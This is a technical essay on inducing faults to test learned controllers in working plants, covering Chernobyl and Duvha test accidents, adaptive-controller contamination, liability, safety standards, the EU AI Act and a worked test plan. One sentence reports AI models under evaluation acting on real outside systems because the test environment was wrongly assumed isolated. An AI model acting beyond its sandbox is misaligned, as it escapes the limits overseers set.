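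The example also shows a weakness of operating records. If the main sensor was the faulty one, the water had been too warm all along, even though every logged reading was within the limit.

Some of the unplanned events in the Trane trials involved only software. Several constraints conflicted, so at times the learned controller had no permitted action. The software that passed its commands to the equipment also changed several times. An FMEA of pumps and valves would not include either event.

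### The easy 95% of hours

The biggest problem with operating records is that learned controllers don't get a representative sample of the work. Google's controller had a restricted range. In the Trane trials, the team used hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers, because a chiller had to stay on or off for two hours and the neural networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Rawat finds the same pattern in other industries, where companies usually use reinforcement learning to control one component of an existing system.

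The table shows how many failures each controller would have in a hypothetical plant that runs for 10,000 hours. The learned controller is in charge for the 9,500 hours when conditions are easy, and the fallback controller takes over for the 500 hours made hard by heatwaves, start-ups or faulty equipment.

| Controller | 9,500 easy hours | 500 hard hours | Total if it ran alone |
|---|---|---|---|
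| Learned | 2 | 10 (never observed) | 12 |
| Fallback | 2 (never observed) | 5 | 7 |

The plant's log contains two failures in 9,500 hours for the learned controller and five in 500 hours for the fallback, so the fallback's hourly failure rate was almost 50 times as high. But if each had run the plant alone for all 10,000 hours, the learned controller would have had 12 failures and the fallback 7.

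The log correctly records seven failures in 10,000 hours for the arrangement as a whole, and an owner who changes nothing can use that figure. But an owner who sees the learned controller's clean record may give it more of the work. If it took over half of the hard hours, the expected number of failures would rise from 7 to 9.5. Such a change is plausible, since Gamble and Gao planned to widen their controller's range as the technology matured.

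Luo and colleagues compared the two controllers only in hours with similar temperature and demand, which removes much of this bias from the energy figures. The same approach would work for failures only in conditions where the learned controller has run. For the hard conditions in which it never ran, the owner needs a simulation or a test that creates them on purpose.

Operators affect the record too. If an operator takes over as soon as a tank level starts to drift, the log contains no failure, and nobody knows whether the controller would have recovered. Plants could log the time, the reason and the state of the equipment at every takeover. Engineers could then start a simulation from that state and leave the learned controller running to see whether it recovers.

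Finally, the accounts of these four projects come largely from companies that developed or sell the technology, and a plant that removes a learned controller after poor results is unlikely to publicize it. The absence of published failures is therefore weak evidence that such controllers rarely fail, though it doesn't mean there were hidden failures at Google, Yokkaichi or Fadhili.

### No independent on-site test

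An outside audit with induced faults would avoid most of these problems. As of October 2026, a search of suppliers' announcements, trade magazines, research papers and government documents, nearly all in English, had found no published example from an operating industrial plant run by a learned controller. Such tests may be described in confidential audit reports, insurers' files or publications in other languages.

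The nearest thing to a test of a learned controller in operation is a Japanese guideline for assessing the reliability of AI in plant safety. *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA), introduces seven worked examples from real assessments. FDMA (2021) summarises one of them, which covers the system by Yokogawa and JSR. But that summary dates from March 2021, ten months before the controller began running the column, so it can't report such a test.

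It is also unclear whether the assessment was independent. According to Yokogawa's customer story, the Yokogawa manager who started the project and the JSR manager he approached had served together on the committee that wrote a guideline of nearly the same name, evidently this one. Their involvement probably made the guideline more practical, and it may be one reason the project planned for AI malfunctions from the start. But an independent test would still require an auditor with no stake in the project to go to the plant, make a sensor drift or a valve stick, and publish what the controller did.

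## What on-site tests have damaged, and who bears the cost

An owner who lets an auditor induce faults in a working plant takes a risk, because tests have wrecked plants before. Two well-documented accidents happened during turbine tests at power stations, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Duvha in South Africa in 2011. Neither plant had a learned controller. In both cases, staff were checking a safety feature.

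### The turbine run-down at Chernobyl

A reactor needs cooling even when the power station loses its electricity supply, and the diesel generators that can run the pumps take time to start. Chernobyl's designers planned to power the pumps in the meantime with the turbine, which keeps spinning and generating some electricity for a while after its steam supply stops.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 1992), usually known as INSAG-7, gives the history of this test and includes the findings of a Soviet commission. Unit 4 had entered service in 1983 without a test of the turbine feature. A test at Unit 3 in 1982 had failed because the turbine's electrical output fell too quickly. After more attempts with modified equipment, the staff scheduled another test for 25 April 1986, when Unit 4 was due to shut down for maintenance (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Chernobyl*).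 They planned to run the test with the reactor producing 700 megawatts (MW) of heat, roughly a fifth of full power.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April, 14:00 | Staff isolate the emergency core cooling, and the grid controller in Kiev asks them to postpone the test |
| 23:10 | Staff resume the power reduction |
| 26 April, 00:28 | Power falls to about 30 MW during a switch between automatic control systems |
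| 00:43 | Staff block the signal that responds to the loss of both turbines |
| 01:03 | Power is steady at 200 MW |
| 01:23:04 | The test begins, and the turbine's steam valves close |
| 01:23:40 | An operator presses the emergency shutdown button |
| 01:23:43 | Alarms signal a rapid rise in power |
| 01:23:49 | An alarm indicates a ruptured fuel channel |

The drop to 30 MW left the reactor in a state nobody had planned for. Xenon, a by-product of the nuclear reaction that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core and held the power down. To get back to even 200 MW, the operators had to withdraw most of the control rods, which also absorb neutrons. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods to stay in the core, but a calculation after the accident put the number at eight. The operators probably didn't know this, because the computer that calculated the number was 50 metres from the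 control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

In this state, two design flaws became dangerous. When more of the cooling water turned to steam, the power rose, which produced more steam. The emergency shutdown could also raise the power at first. Each control rod had a graphite section below its absorbing part, and as a fully withdrawn rod moved down, graphite replaced water in the lower core. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorber arrived.

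The Soviet commission on the Chernobyl accident found no reading that required action between the start of the test and when the operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and it couldn't establish why he pressed it. An abort limit on reactor power would not have helped, because the power stayed steady until he tried to stop the reactor. The commission suspected that an emergency shutdown would have damaged the core at any time after about 00:30, almost an hour before the test began.

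In 1986, Soviet experts blamed the Chernobyl accident almost entirely on the staff, partly for disabling protections. INSAG largely accepted this at the time, but revised its view in 1992. Isolating the emergency cooling was an approved step in the test and didn't affect the accident, although INSAG criticised the staff for running the reactor without it for about 11 hours. Normal procedures required the staff to block, at low power, the signal that shut down the reactor when both turbines stopped. Leaving that signal active might only have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier. There was also no rule against running below 700 MW, although the Soviet experts had claimed there was.

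INSAG now put more weight on the reactor's design. Engineers had noticed the problem with the rods at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and said he would change the design, but never did. INSAG still considered it a serious error that the staff had changed the test conditions on the spot.

The role of the slowing pumps is still disputed. INSAG thinks they probably contributed, because a lower flow lets more water turn to steam. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer for operations, replied in Nuclear Engineering International that the flow fell by only 10% and the automatic regulator compensated. The commission's data partly support him, since they show no rise in power before the operator pressed the button.

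Nuclear News quotes the Soviet report of 1986, which described the test programme's section on safety measures as "drafted in a purely formal way". The later commission found nothing wrong with the idea of the test, but concluded that the programme's writers didn't understand how the reactor would behave. It also thought the test should not have been treated as purely electrical. The rules of the time let the plant's managers go ahead without approval from the reactor's designers or the regulator. An auditor could make a similar mistake by classing the injection of a false sensor signal as a software test, even though real valves and pumps will respond to the signal.

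### The overspeed test at Duvha

A turbine that suddenly loses its electrical load speeds up and can tear itself apart if the steam keeps flowing. Many turbines therefore have a mechanical trip, which Taylor and Smith describe. A spring holds a bolt in the spinning shaft. At a certain speed, the bolt moves outward far enough to hit a lever, which releases the oil pressure that keeps the steam valves open.

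South African law requires a yearly test of this mechanism. An operator gradually opens a steam valve until the trip stops the turbine. On the evening of 9 February 2011, staff at Duvha disconnected Unit 4 from the grid to carry out the test. The turbine normally ran at 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), and the bolt was supposed to act at about 10% above that, according to Fin24's *Eskom reports 600MW electricity shortage* (2011).

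This time the trip didn't work. According to a parliamentary committee's summary published by the monitoring site People's Assembly, the electronic speed governor also failed to limit the speed, and a modification to it let the turbine accelerate unusually fast. Once the speed passed 3,500 rpm, the operators had only seconds to reach the emergency buttons. The turbine broke up at about 4,100 rpm, throwing out blades, shaft couplings and bearing supports, and a fire started. Slides in JOIFF's *Steam Turbine Failure During Overspeed Test* (2011) show that debris damaged the roof 20 metres above the turbine deck. Nobody was hurt.

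The station's owner, the state power company Eskom, investigated with experts appointed by its insurers. In a statement reproduced in Politicsweb's *Eskom's profits at R12.8bn so far* (2011), it named the 2004 modification as the root cause and an operator's failure to follow the test procedure as the direct cause. Eskom didn't say which step the operator got wrong or why the bolt failed. Its chief executive also blamed poor management in several areas.

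Eskom at first expected the unit to return in mid-2012. But in the year to March 2013, it still attributed a 1.17% loss of generating capability to the outage. The unit normally supplied about 1.4% of Eskom's output, according to a minister's reply in the National Assembly. If the two percentages are comparable, the unit was out for about ten months of that year, and for nearly two years in total.

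### What went wrong in both tests

At both plants, the staff relied on a safeguard that didn't work. The Chernobyl staff had disabled some protections, but that probably made little difference. The damage came from the emergency shutdown, which was still active. The published findings on Duvha don't mention any protection disabled for the test, but the modification had weakened the governor that should have backed up the bolt. An overspeed test creates the danger the trip is meant to prevent, so testers need to know beforehand that a second safeguard works.

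Staff also departed from the plan in both tests. At Chernobyl they accepted 200 MW instead of 700, and at Duvha the operator deviated from the procedure. The same pattern appeared in August 2021 at Medupi, another Eskom station, during diagnostic work rather than a planned test. Workers looking for a leak on a hydrogen-filled generator let air in while enough hydrogen remained to ignite, and the generator exploded. Eskom later confirmed that they hadn't followed standard procedures (Energize, *Eskom reintegrates Medupi Unit 4 with interim generation solution*).

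The evidence for pressure to finish is weaker. At Chernobyl, the grid controller's request had already delayed the test by nine hours, and cancelling it would probably have meant waiting for the next maintenance shutdown. INSAG mentions production pressure in the Soviet nuclear industry, but doesn't show that it led to the decisions made that night. Eskom's *Shift performance, grow sustainably* (2012) reports that the company had 36 overdue maintenance outages at the end of March 2011, but no published finding connects this backlog with the test.

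An abort limit is useful only if there is a safe way to stop in time, and neither crew had one. The Duvha operators would have had to react within seconds, and at Chernobyl the emergency stop was itself dangerous. Testers also need conditions for cancelling a test before it begins, such as a reactor power below 700 MW. INSAG advises stopping when a procedure doesn't work as planned, and assessing any change through a process agreed in advance.

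A learned controller could make an unplanned operating state harder to notice. The Chernobyl operators kept the power steady by withdrawing control rods, which used up the reserve they needed for a shutdown. Similarly, a controller trained to hold a temperature may respond to an injected fault by, for example, opening a cooling valve to 95% to keep the water at 20 °C. The test then looks like a success, although almost no cooling capacity is left. Testers therefore have to monitor both the temperature and how far each valve and pump is from its limit.

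Disabling an interlock for a test may also be riskier with a learned controller. If the interlock has always stopped the plant at a certain pressure, the training data contain nothing above that pressure, and nobody knows what the controller will do above it. Time pressure during testing depends more on people than on the type of controller, although frequent retraining adds tests to the schedule.

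Testers can also be wrong about what their test is connected to. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that models under evaluation had acted on real outside systems because the test environment was wrongly assumed to be isolated. In a plant, a supposedly offline copy of the controller might still have a working connection to the valves.

### A controller that keeps learning from the test

After an ordinary sensor test, the testers remove the false signal and the controller works as before. An adaptive controller may not, because it has learned from the false readings. Suppose the controller in the cooling plant keeps a correction for its supply sensor and updates it every five minutes:

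new correction = 0.98 × old correction + 0.02 × apparent sensor error.

The testers make the sensor read 3 °C high for four hours. After 48 updates, the controller subtracts about 1.9 °C from every reading. When the testers remove the fault, the sensor reads correctly again, but the controller still subtracts 1.9 °C, so it lets the water get too warm. The correction takes another 12 hours to fall below 0.1 °C, and the auditor may have left by then.

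This case is fairly harmless because the controller unlearns the error as fast as it learned it, but other controllers may not. In the F-15, a dead zone kept one weight from changing even while the aircraft was oscillating, and a plant controller with a similar dead zone could keep a wrong correction indefinitely. Many reinforcement-learning programs also store past readings and train on them repeatedly. A store of 100,000 readings taken five minutes apart covers 347 days, so the false readings from a four-hour test could influence the controller for most of a year.

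A language-model agent can have the same problem even if its weights never change. If it keeps notes between shifts, it may record during the test that a sensor is unreliable, then ignore correct readings from that sensor weeks later.

After a test, testers have to restore the controller's stored readings and notes as well as the saved parameters they restore between repeated runs. They also have to mark the test period in the plant's data archive, or the supplier may train the next version on the false readings. Restoring the controller discards anything useful it learned in the meantime, but for a four-hour test this hardly matters. Switching off learning during the test also avoids contamination, but then the test doesn't cover the controller that normally runs the plant.

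### Who pays

Both Eskom accidents were expensive, and the owner did not bear all of the cost.

| | Duvha Unit 4 | Medupi Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 575 MW | 800 MW |
| Cost | Insurance claim "considerably less" than R3 billion | Repair estimate of R2.5 billion in 2022 |
| Time out of service | Nearly two years, by the estimate above | Three years and eleven months |
| Insurance | Insurers agreed to settle, with part left for Eskom to pay | Eskom's own insurance company accepted the claim as admissible |

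Lost production can cost more than the repair. The minister's reply put Duvha's lost output at about 4,000 gigawatt hours a year. At Eskom's average 2011 price of 55.3 South African cents per kilowatt hour, that output was worth R2.2 billion a year. Eskom's actual loss differed because its other stations could replace some of the output, though partly with expensive gas turbines. Customers were also exposed to power shortages. In late 2011, Eskom forecast an almost continuous shortage of up to 1,000 MW over the next three months, and the damaged unit could have covered more than half of that.

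Garg, Shah and Weingarth (2011) estimate in *Dynamic Positioning Power Plant System Reliability and Design* that a single power outage on a ship can cost millions of dollars in revenue. Two of them worked for a protection equipment maker and the third for a drilling contractor.

Even a successful test uses up some equipment life, as with the live short circuits on ships. The outward force on a turbine's blades grows with the square of its speed, so a test at 3,300 rpm puts 21% more stress on them than normal operation. At 4,100 rpm, the stress was 87% higher. An owner can roughly estimate the cost of the wear. To use invented numbers, if a $10 million rotor can take 5,000 start-ups and one test wears it as much as ten start-ups, the test uses up 0.2% of its life, or $20,000. The manufacturer may be the only one who knows the real numbers.

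The insurers at Duvha agreed to settle although an operator had broken the rules. It may have helped that the law required the test. An insurer could see a voluntary test with induced faults as an extra risk that the owner should have declared, so the owner should get the insurer's written agreement first. In 2022, Eskom was still discussing with its insurers who would pay for what at Medupi (TechCentral, 2022). One of them was ESCAP, a captive insurer owned by Eskom (Creamer Media, *Eskom sets August 2024 target date for return of damaged Medupi 4*, 2022), so Eskom itself bears any loss that ESCAP doesn't pass on to other insurers.

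Warranties usually cover defects, and a manufacturer can argue that damage from a deliberately induced fault is not a defect. With a learned controller, the makers of the pumps, the control system and the AI can blame one another. The owner can ask all of them to approve the test plan beforehand. At Duvha, Eskom later replaced the 2004 modification with one the manufacturer had approved.

An auditor who charges $200,000 for a test can't realistically cover $10 million of damage, so the contract will probably cap the auditor's liability and leave the rest to the operator. The operator will then want the right to stop the test at any time. That right is reasonable, but it also lets the operator end a test that is going badly for the controller. A contract could allow the operator to stop for any reason, as long as the auditor records the reason and a stopped test doesn't count as a pass. Both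 sides also need copies of the controller from before and after the test. Without these copies, they have little chance of settling whether a failure three weeks later came from contamination.

Finally, the owner may want to keep the results secret, since they can reveal weaknesses to competitors, customers or attackers. Eskom, for instance, never gave the size of the Duvha claim. But other plants may have the same weaknesses. Chernobyl's operators didn't know what had caused an accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad in 1975, and the warning from Ignalina about the control rods led to no changes. An auditor could agree to keep the plant's name and production data secret but retain the right to report defects to the supplier and to other users of the same controller.

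### When a test is worth its risk

Leaving a plant untested is also risky. At the Dallman power station in Illinois in 2007, a turbine destroyed itself when its generator breaker opened and the steam valves failed to close fully. This happened on a Saturday evening. On a weekday, the 14 people who normally worked in a workshop where a wall collapsed would have been in immediate danger (IChemE). At Duvha, the governor fault had existed since 2004, and the same combination of failures could have wrecked the turbine after a sudden loss of load in normal service.

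A simple calculation can compare the two risks. The test is most dangerous when the plant has the very defect that the testers are looking for, so the probability of a defect, q, affects both the benefit and the risk:

net benefit = q × (d × s × L − h × D) − K.

The values in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Probability that the plant has a hidden defect | 10% |
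| d | Probability that the test reveals the defect | 80% |
| s | Probability that the defect would otherwise cause an accident in service | 25% |
| L | Cost of an accident in service | $20 million |
| h | Probability that the defect causes an accident during the test | 10% |
| D | Cost of an accident during the test | $10 million |
| K | Staff, lost production and wear | $150,000 |

With these values, the expected benefit is 10% × ($4 million − $1 million) − $150,000, or $150,000. The test breaks even when q is 5%. If bench tests have already found and fixed most defects, so that q is only 4%, the on-site test loses $30,000 on average.

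The result also depends heavily on h. If h is 40%, the test isn't worth doing at any value of q, because it would cause as much damage as it prevents. At Duvha, h was probably high, since the bolt and the governor both failed. Checking the backup safeguard before the test is often the cheapest improvement. If that lowers h from 10% to 1%, the net benefit in the example rises to $240,000.

Testing at the right time can also help. The Soviet commission thought the run-down test should have been part of the checks before Unit 4 entered service. The test would probably have been much safer then, because with fresh fuel, extra steam would have lowered the reactor's power instead of raising it. At Duvha, a bench test of the modified governor in 2004 might have found the fault without running the turbine.

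The calculation is much less useful when an accident could cause enormous damage. If D is $10 billion, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident during the test adds $1 million to the test's expected cost, and a few dozen tests without an accident can't show that the chance is that low.

Whether a test is worth doing can also depend on whose costs are counted. Suppose customers and neighbours would bear half the cost of an accident in service, while the owner would bear the full cost of the test and any damage it causes. The test in the example would still have a net benefit of $150,000 for everyone combined, but the owner would have a net loss of $50,000. A rational owner would therefore refuse the test unless the law required it, as it did at Duvha.

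## What standards and laws let an auditor demand

Duvha ran its yearly overspeed test because South African law required it. None of the main standards and laws for industrial control yet requires a comparable test of a learned controller, which would mean inducing faults in the running plant and watching how the controller responds. The strictest rules apply to the safety instrumented system, so an auditor can demand a good deal of evidence about the interlocks but very little about the network that chooses the set points.

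### Tests of the safety system

The general safety standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Part 2 of the 2010 edition highly recommends fault-insertion testing when a system's self-checks have to detect at least 90% of dangerous hardware failures. A tester might short-circuit a pin on an input card and check whether the card reports a fault. Testers normally do this on a bench. A manufacturer that skips such tests has to give its reasons in writing. The assessor has to be more independent at higher SILs, up to a separate organisation at SIL 4.

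The 2010 edition contains little on AI. One table in Part 3 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. This entry concerns programs that use AI to correct faults, though it is sometimes mistaken for a ban on machine learning. A neural network inside a safety function would still have to meet the ordinary software requirements, and retraining it would be a software modification. In an assessor's template, the 61508 Association (2023) asks for a plan that covers modification as well as development and validation.

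IEC 61511 applies the same principles to refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. Its 2016 edition requires the owner to validate the installed safety system before the hazards are present, and this includes inducing faults. Testers check that the system responds correctly to invalid sensor values and to a loss of power or compressed air, and that it returns to the right state when the supply is restored. Later, periodic proof tests check the whole chain from sensor to valve for hidden faults.

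IEC 61511 has no separate rules for AI, and a learned controller that chooses set points is part of the ordinary control system. The owner still has to show that this system, including the controller, can't interfere with the safety system. An auditor could reasonably ask the testers to overwrite the controller's commands with extreme values and trip an interlock at the same time. But the standard doesn't prescribe this test, so the owner might offer an analysis of the wiring and software instead.

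### Guidance written for AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, appeared in January 2024. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design safety functions, and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. Most plants with a learned controller fall into the last category.

TR 5469 also grades AI by its influence on safety. It distinguishes AI that can affect a safety function indirectly from AI that engineers have separated from the function well enough that it can't. A supplier would presumably prefer the second label. But if a controller drives the plant to its pressure limit more often, the interlock has to act more often, so the controller affects the interlock indirectly even if no cable connects them.

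The document discusses virtual and physical testing, fault models and ways of switching to a backup. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, so a plant can't violate it. ISO and IEC are turning it into a technical specification, TS 22440, which can contain requirements. BSI, the British standards body, describes the same three uses in the scope of TS 22440. Comments closed on 11 April 2026 for the committee draft of the worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

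An auditor could already cite DNV's recommended practice *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023) in a contract. According to slides by Hafver (2025) of DNV, it sets requirements for AI components, collecting evidence and the assurance process. Hafver also distinguishes testing the AI from testing the system that contains it. Fault injection fits easily into such a process, but the parties have to agree on which faults to induce and where.

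DNV acknowledges the problem of retraining more openly than most. Its certificates are normally valid for three to five years, but it warns that each new data point could invalidate the certificate of an AI-enabled system. If that warning is taken literally, a certificate for a controller that adapts every five minutes could lapse within five minutes. A fixed policy is easier to certify, because the certificate can name one file of weights and lapse when the supplier replaces that file.

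### Which controllers the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, and most of its testing duties concern "high-risk" systems. An industrial controller can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, for which EU product law requires a third-party assessment. Or it may be a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical production isn't on that list, so if the Yokkaichi distillation column were in Europe, its controller could be high-risk only as a safety component of a product in the first group.

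Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that a plant uses solely for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance or efficiency, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that only saves energy in a data centre would probably not count as one.

The amended law is harder to apply to a controller like the one at the Fadhili gas plant. A serious mistake there could release hydrogen sulphide, but the interlocks should prevent it. The law doesn't say whether to judge the danger with or without the interlocks working. If the interlocks count, an owner could take a controller out of the high-risk class by installing better protection, which would improve safety but also remove the legal duty to test the controller.

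### What the AI Act requires, and when

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" and permits backup and fail-safe plans, among other means. This is the closest the law comes to requiring fault tolerance, and it is vague. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in the provision and hope to inform the technical standards meant to supply the missing detail.

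The European Commission's *Article 9* is more specific. It requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to test the system before selling it or putting it into service, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. For instance, a provider that promised its controller would mishandle at most 5% of faults would need, by the earlier calculation, 59 tests with no mishandled faults to support this at 95% confidence. But the law lets the provider choose the threshold and the faults, and makes testing in real-world conditions optional.

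Providers of high-risk controllers for water, gas, heating and electricity supply carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Public authorities can investigate, but a private auditor gets no right to enter the plant.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in service, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A provider could therefore describe its monthly retraining in advance and avoid a new assessment each month. This is sensible if the plan includes new fault tests for each version, so an auditor should ask to see the plan.

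None of these duties applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Official Journal published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026, just before the duties were due to start. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. A controller in service by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the European Union doesn't specify whether retraining counts. If public authorities are the intended users, as with some municipal waterworks, the controller has to comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

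Article 60 lets providers test in real conditions. It has applied since 2 August 2026, sooner than the duties, and the Omnibus extended it to product safety components. A provider can test for up to six months, with one extension, under a plan the authorities have approved. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the provider is liable for any damage.

Article 60 also requires that people can reverse and disregard the system's decisions. This could be hard to meet in a plant, because an operator can reverse a set-point change in seconds but not the overheating it has already caused. More importantly, the article covers tests that a provider chooses to run before the system enters service, and it gives an auditor no power to demand a test later.

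### Machines that keep learning

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. A compressor or a paper machine counts as machinery under the regulation, but a whole refinery generally doesn't, even though it contains many machines.

The regulation requires a third-party assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A learned system that stops a paper machine when somebody reaches into it could need this assessment, but a policy that only chooses the steam pressure for drying the paper would not. It is less clear whether a network that engineers train once and then freeze is "self-evolving".

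Some requirements apply to self-evolving control systems more generally. The system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Rules that the machine generates while learning must not lead to hazardous situations. A manufacturer could induce faults to show that a system meets these requirements, but the regulation doesn't prescribe this method.

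The Omnibus also took machinery out of the main part of the AI Act. The European Commission has to write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated, not dropped. In principle, manufacturers won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*). Real-world tests of high-risk AI in machinery, if done outside the official test schemes known as regulatory sandboxes, now require a member state to allow them and adopt a framework.

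### Nuclear regulators and security agencies

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper in September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It offers principles, such as weighing the consequences of an AI failure and the system's degree of autonomy, but no test programme. The start-up tests described earlier, in which operators trip the turbine or cut outside power, would exercise a learned controller if one were running at the time, but they were designed for the plant as a whole and don't include faults chosen to mislead a neural network.

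CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance from American security agencies and their partners in six other countries. It covers the use of AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The risks it lists include process models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. Both would make good test cases, but the guidance is voluntary, so an auditor can cite it only as good practice.

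### The same four questions for each

| Instrument | Does it require induced faults? | Where? | By whom? | Again after retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Highly recommended for safety hardware that needs strong self-checks | Normally on a bench | Manufacturer, with an independent assessor | Some retesting, if the network is inside a safety function |
| IEC 61511 | Yes, for the safety system | On site | Plant owner | Only if a safety function is affected; proof tests recur anyway |
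| TR 5469 (TS 22440 in preparation) | No | Discusses physical and virtual tests | Not prescribed | Not prescribed |
| DNV's recommended practice | By agreement, case by case | By agreement | The parties to the contract | Evidence needs frequent updating |
| EU AI Act | Requires testing, but doesn't name induced faults | Provider's choice | Provider, with an outside body for some products | After a substantial modification, unless planned in advance |
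| EU Machinery Regulation | Not named | Not prescribed | Manufacturer, with an outside body for self-evolving safety components | Only after a substantial modification |
| Nuclear regulators | In plant start-up tests, with none specific to AI | On site | Plant operator | No AI-specific rule |
| CISA and partners | No | Not prescribed | Not prescribed | Not prescribed |

### Certifying only the protection

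Suppliers commonly avoid these requirements by keeping the learned controller outside every safety function, so the owner certifies only the independent protection. Google, Yokogawa and the simulated acetone plant all use some version of this design. It is a good design because nobody can yet show by testing that a large network fails less than once in a million hours, whereas engineers have decades of experience with pressure switches and relief valves.

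The argument has a weak point, however, because the safety of the plant also depends on how often the protection has to act:

accidents per year = demands per year × probability that the protection fails on demand.

Suppose a conventional controller lets the pressure reach the interlock's limit once every ten years, and the interlock fails one time in 200. That gives one accident every 2,000 years. If a learned controller reaches the limit every two years, there is one accident every 400 years. The accident is now five times as frequent, although the interlock is the same and its certificate is still valid. If the interlock is needed more than about once a year, the standards no longer allow this formula and instead rate the interlock by its dangerous failures per hour.

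Under IEC 61511, the owner may not assume that the ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless that system meets the standard. The owner also has to compare the actual number of demands on the interlocks with the number assumed in the hazard analysis. So the auditor can ask for a list of every interlock activation since the learned controller took over, with its cause. A first year without demands is weak evidence of a low demand rate, because it takes 30 years without one to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in ten years. Inducing faults, mostly in simulation, is the only practical way to learn more before then.

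The protection also has to be independent in practice, so the interlock can't share a pressure sensor with the controller. An auditor can test this by falsifying the controller's reading at the sensor and checking whether the interlock's reading changes too.

Even when the protection works perfectly, the owner has problems that a safety certificate doesn't cover. An interlock that shuts the plant down safely has worked as intended, but the owner loses production and has to restart the plant, which carries its own risks. At the acetone plant's assumed $20,000 per stop, a controller that causes one stop a month would cost the owner $240,000 a year, even if every shutdown were safe.

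Equipment can also wear out while every reading stays within its limits, so an interlock on temperature or pressure does not trip. If a valve lasts for 500,000 movements and a learned controller adjusts it once a minute to save a little steam, the valve will make 525,600 movements a year and wear out in less than twelve months.

Lost output is even harder to notice. If a sensor drifts and the controller responds by running the plant 5% slower, the plant is arguably safer, and the loss may go on for months. An owner who cares about such losses has to write limits into the audit contract: a maximum number of trips, a limit on valve movements and a minimum output for each fault the auditor will induce.

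## An on-site test of a learned controller, worked through

An audit contract with such limits needs a test plan. Nobody seems to have published one for a learned controller in a working plant, so this section illustrates one for an invented plant. Many of its steps come from published procedures for conventional controls in buildings and nuclear plants.

The plant supplies chilled water to a data hall whose servers give off 1 megawatt (MW) of heat. Two chillers run and two identical ones are on standby. The loop holds 50 m³ of water, nearly all of it in a well-mixed buffer tank between the chillers and the servers. The water is normally at 11 °C and is allowed to warm by 6 °C, to 17 °C. That limit is plausible because, in simulations reported in *Thermal Performance Evaluation of a Data Center Cooling System under Fault Conditions*, the air reaching the servers stayed within the recommended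 range up to a water temperature of 17 °C.

Every five minutes, a learned controller chooses the water temperature, the pump speeds and which chillers run. After a loss of cooling, the fallback controller needs eight minutes to start the standby chillers and match the heat load again.

### Which faults, and in what order

The testers collect candidate faults from the plant's FMEA, its maintenance records and a simulator search.

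| Fault | Source | Worst likely effect | Time to undo | Order on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller loses its network link | Records | Set points stay frozen until the fallback takes over | Seconds | 1 |
| Supply sensor reads 2 °C low | Records | Water settles at 13 °C | Seconds to remove, minutes to cool the water | 2 |
| Flow meter freezes while the load rises | Simulator search | Pumps run too slowly | Seconds to remove, minutes to cool the water | 3 |
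| One running chiller trips | FMEA | Half the cooling lost | 8 minutes | 4 |
| Both running chillers trip | FMEA | All cooling lost | 8 minutes | 5 |
| Refrigerant leaks out | FMEA | Damaged chiller, gas in the plant room | Days | Simulator only |

Engineers who use an FMEA to improve a design usually start with the worst risks. On site, it's safer to start with the mildest fault that testers can undo quickly, because each test also checks the equipment and procedures that the next one relies on.

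Multiplying a severity score by a reversibility score may put a fault that nobody can undo in the middle of the list if its severity is moderate. The refrigerant leak should stay off the site list whatever its score.

### Two weeks in shadow mode

In shadow mode, the learned controller receives live readings and proposes actions while the fallback runs the plant. Two weeks of this produce 4,032 proposals.

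*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman et al., 2026) describes a learned cooling controller that has run in shadow mode on 104 air-conditioning units in a hotel since September 2026. In 23% of the readings from one type of unit, the fan was off, although it had always been on in the historical data. The controller hadn't been trained on this type, and its proposals for it also jumped between extremes. It is much better to find problems like these before a fault test, because during the test they would be hard to separate from the effect of the fault.

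The testers also have to confirm that the controller is disconnected from the equipment. Ali and colleagues verified two independent blocks on its commands. Their software tests found that 78 of the 104 units showed the controller as active when its commands were blank. A status label is therefore weak evidence of whether the controller is driving the equipment, and someone should watch a valve to check.

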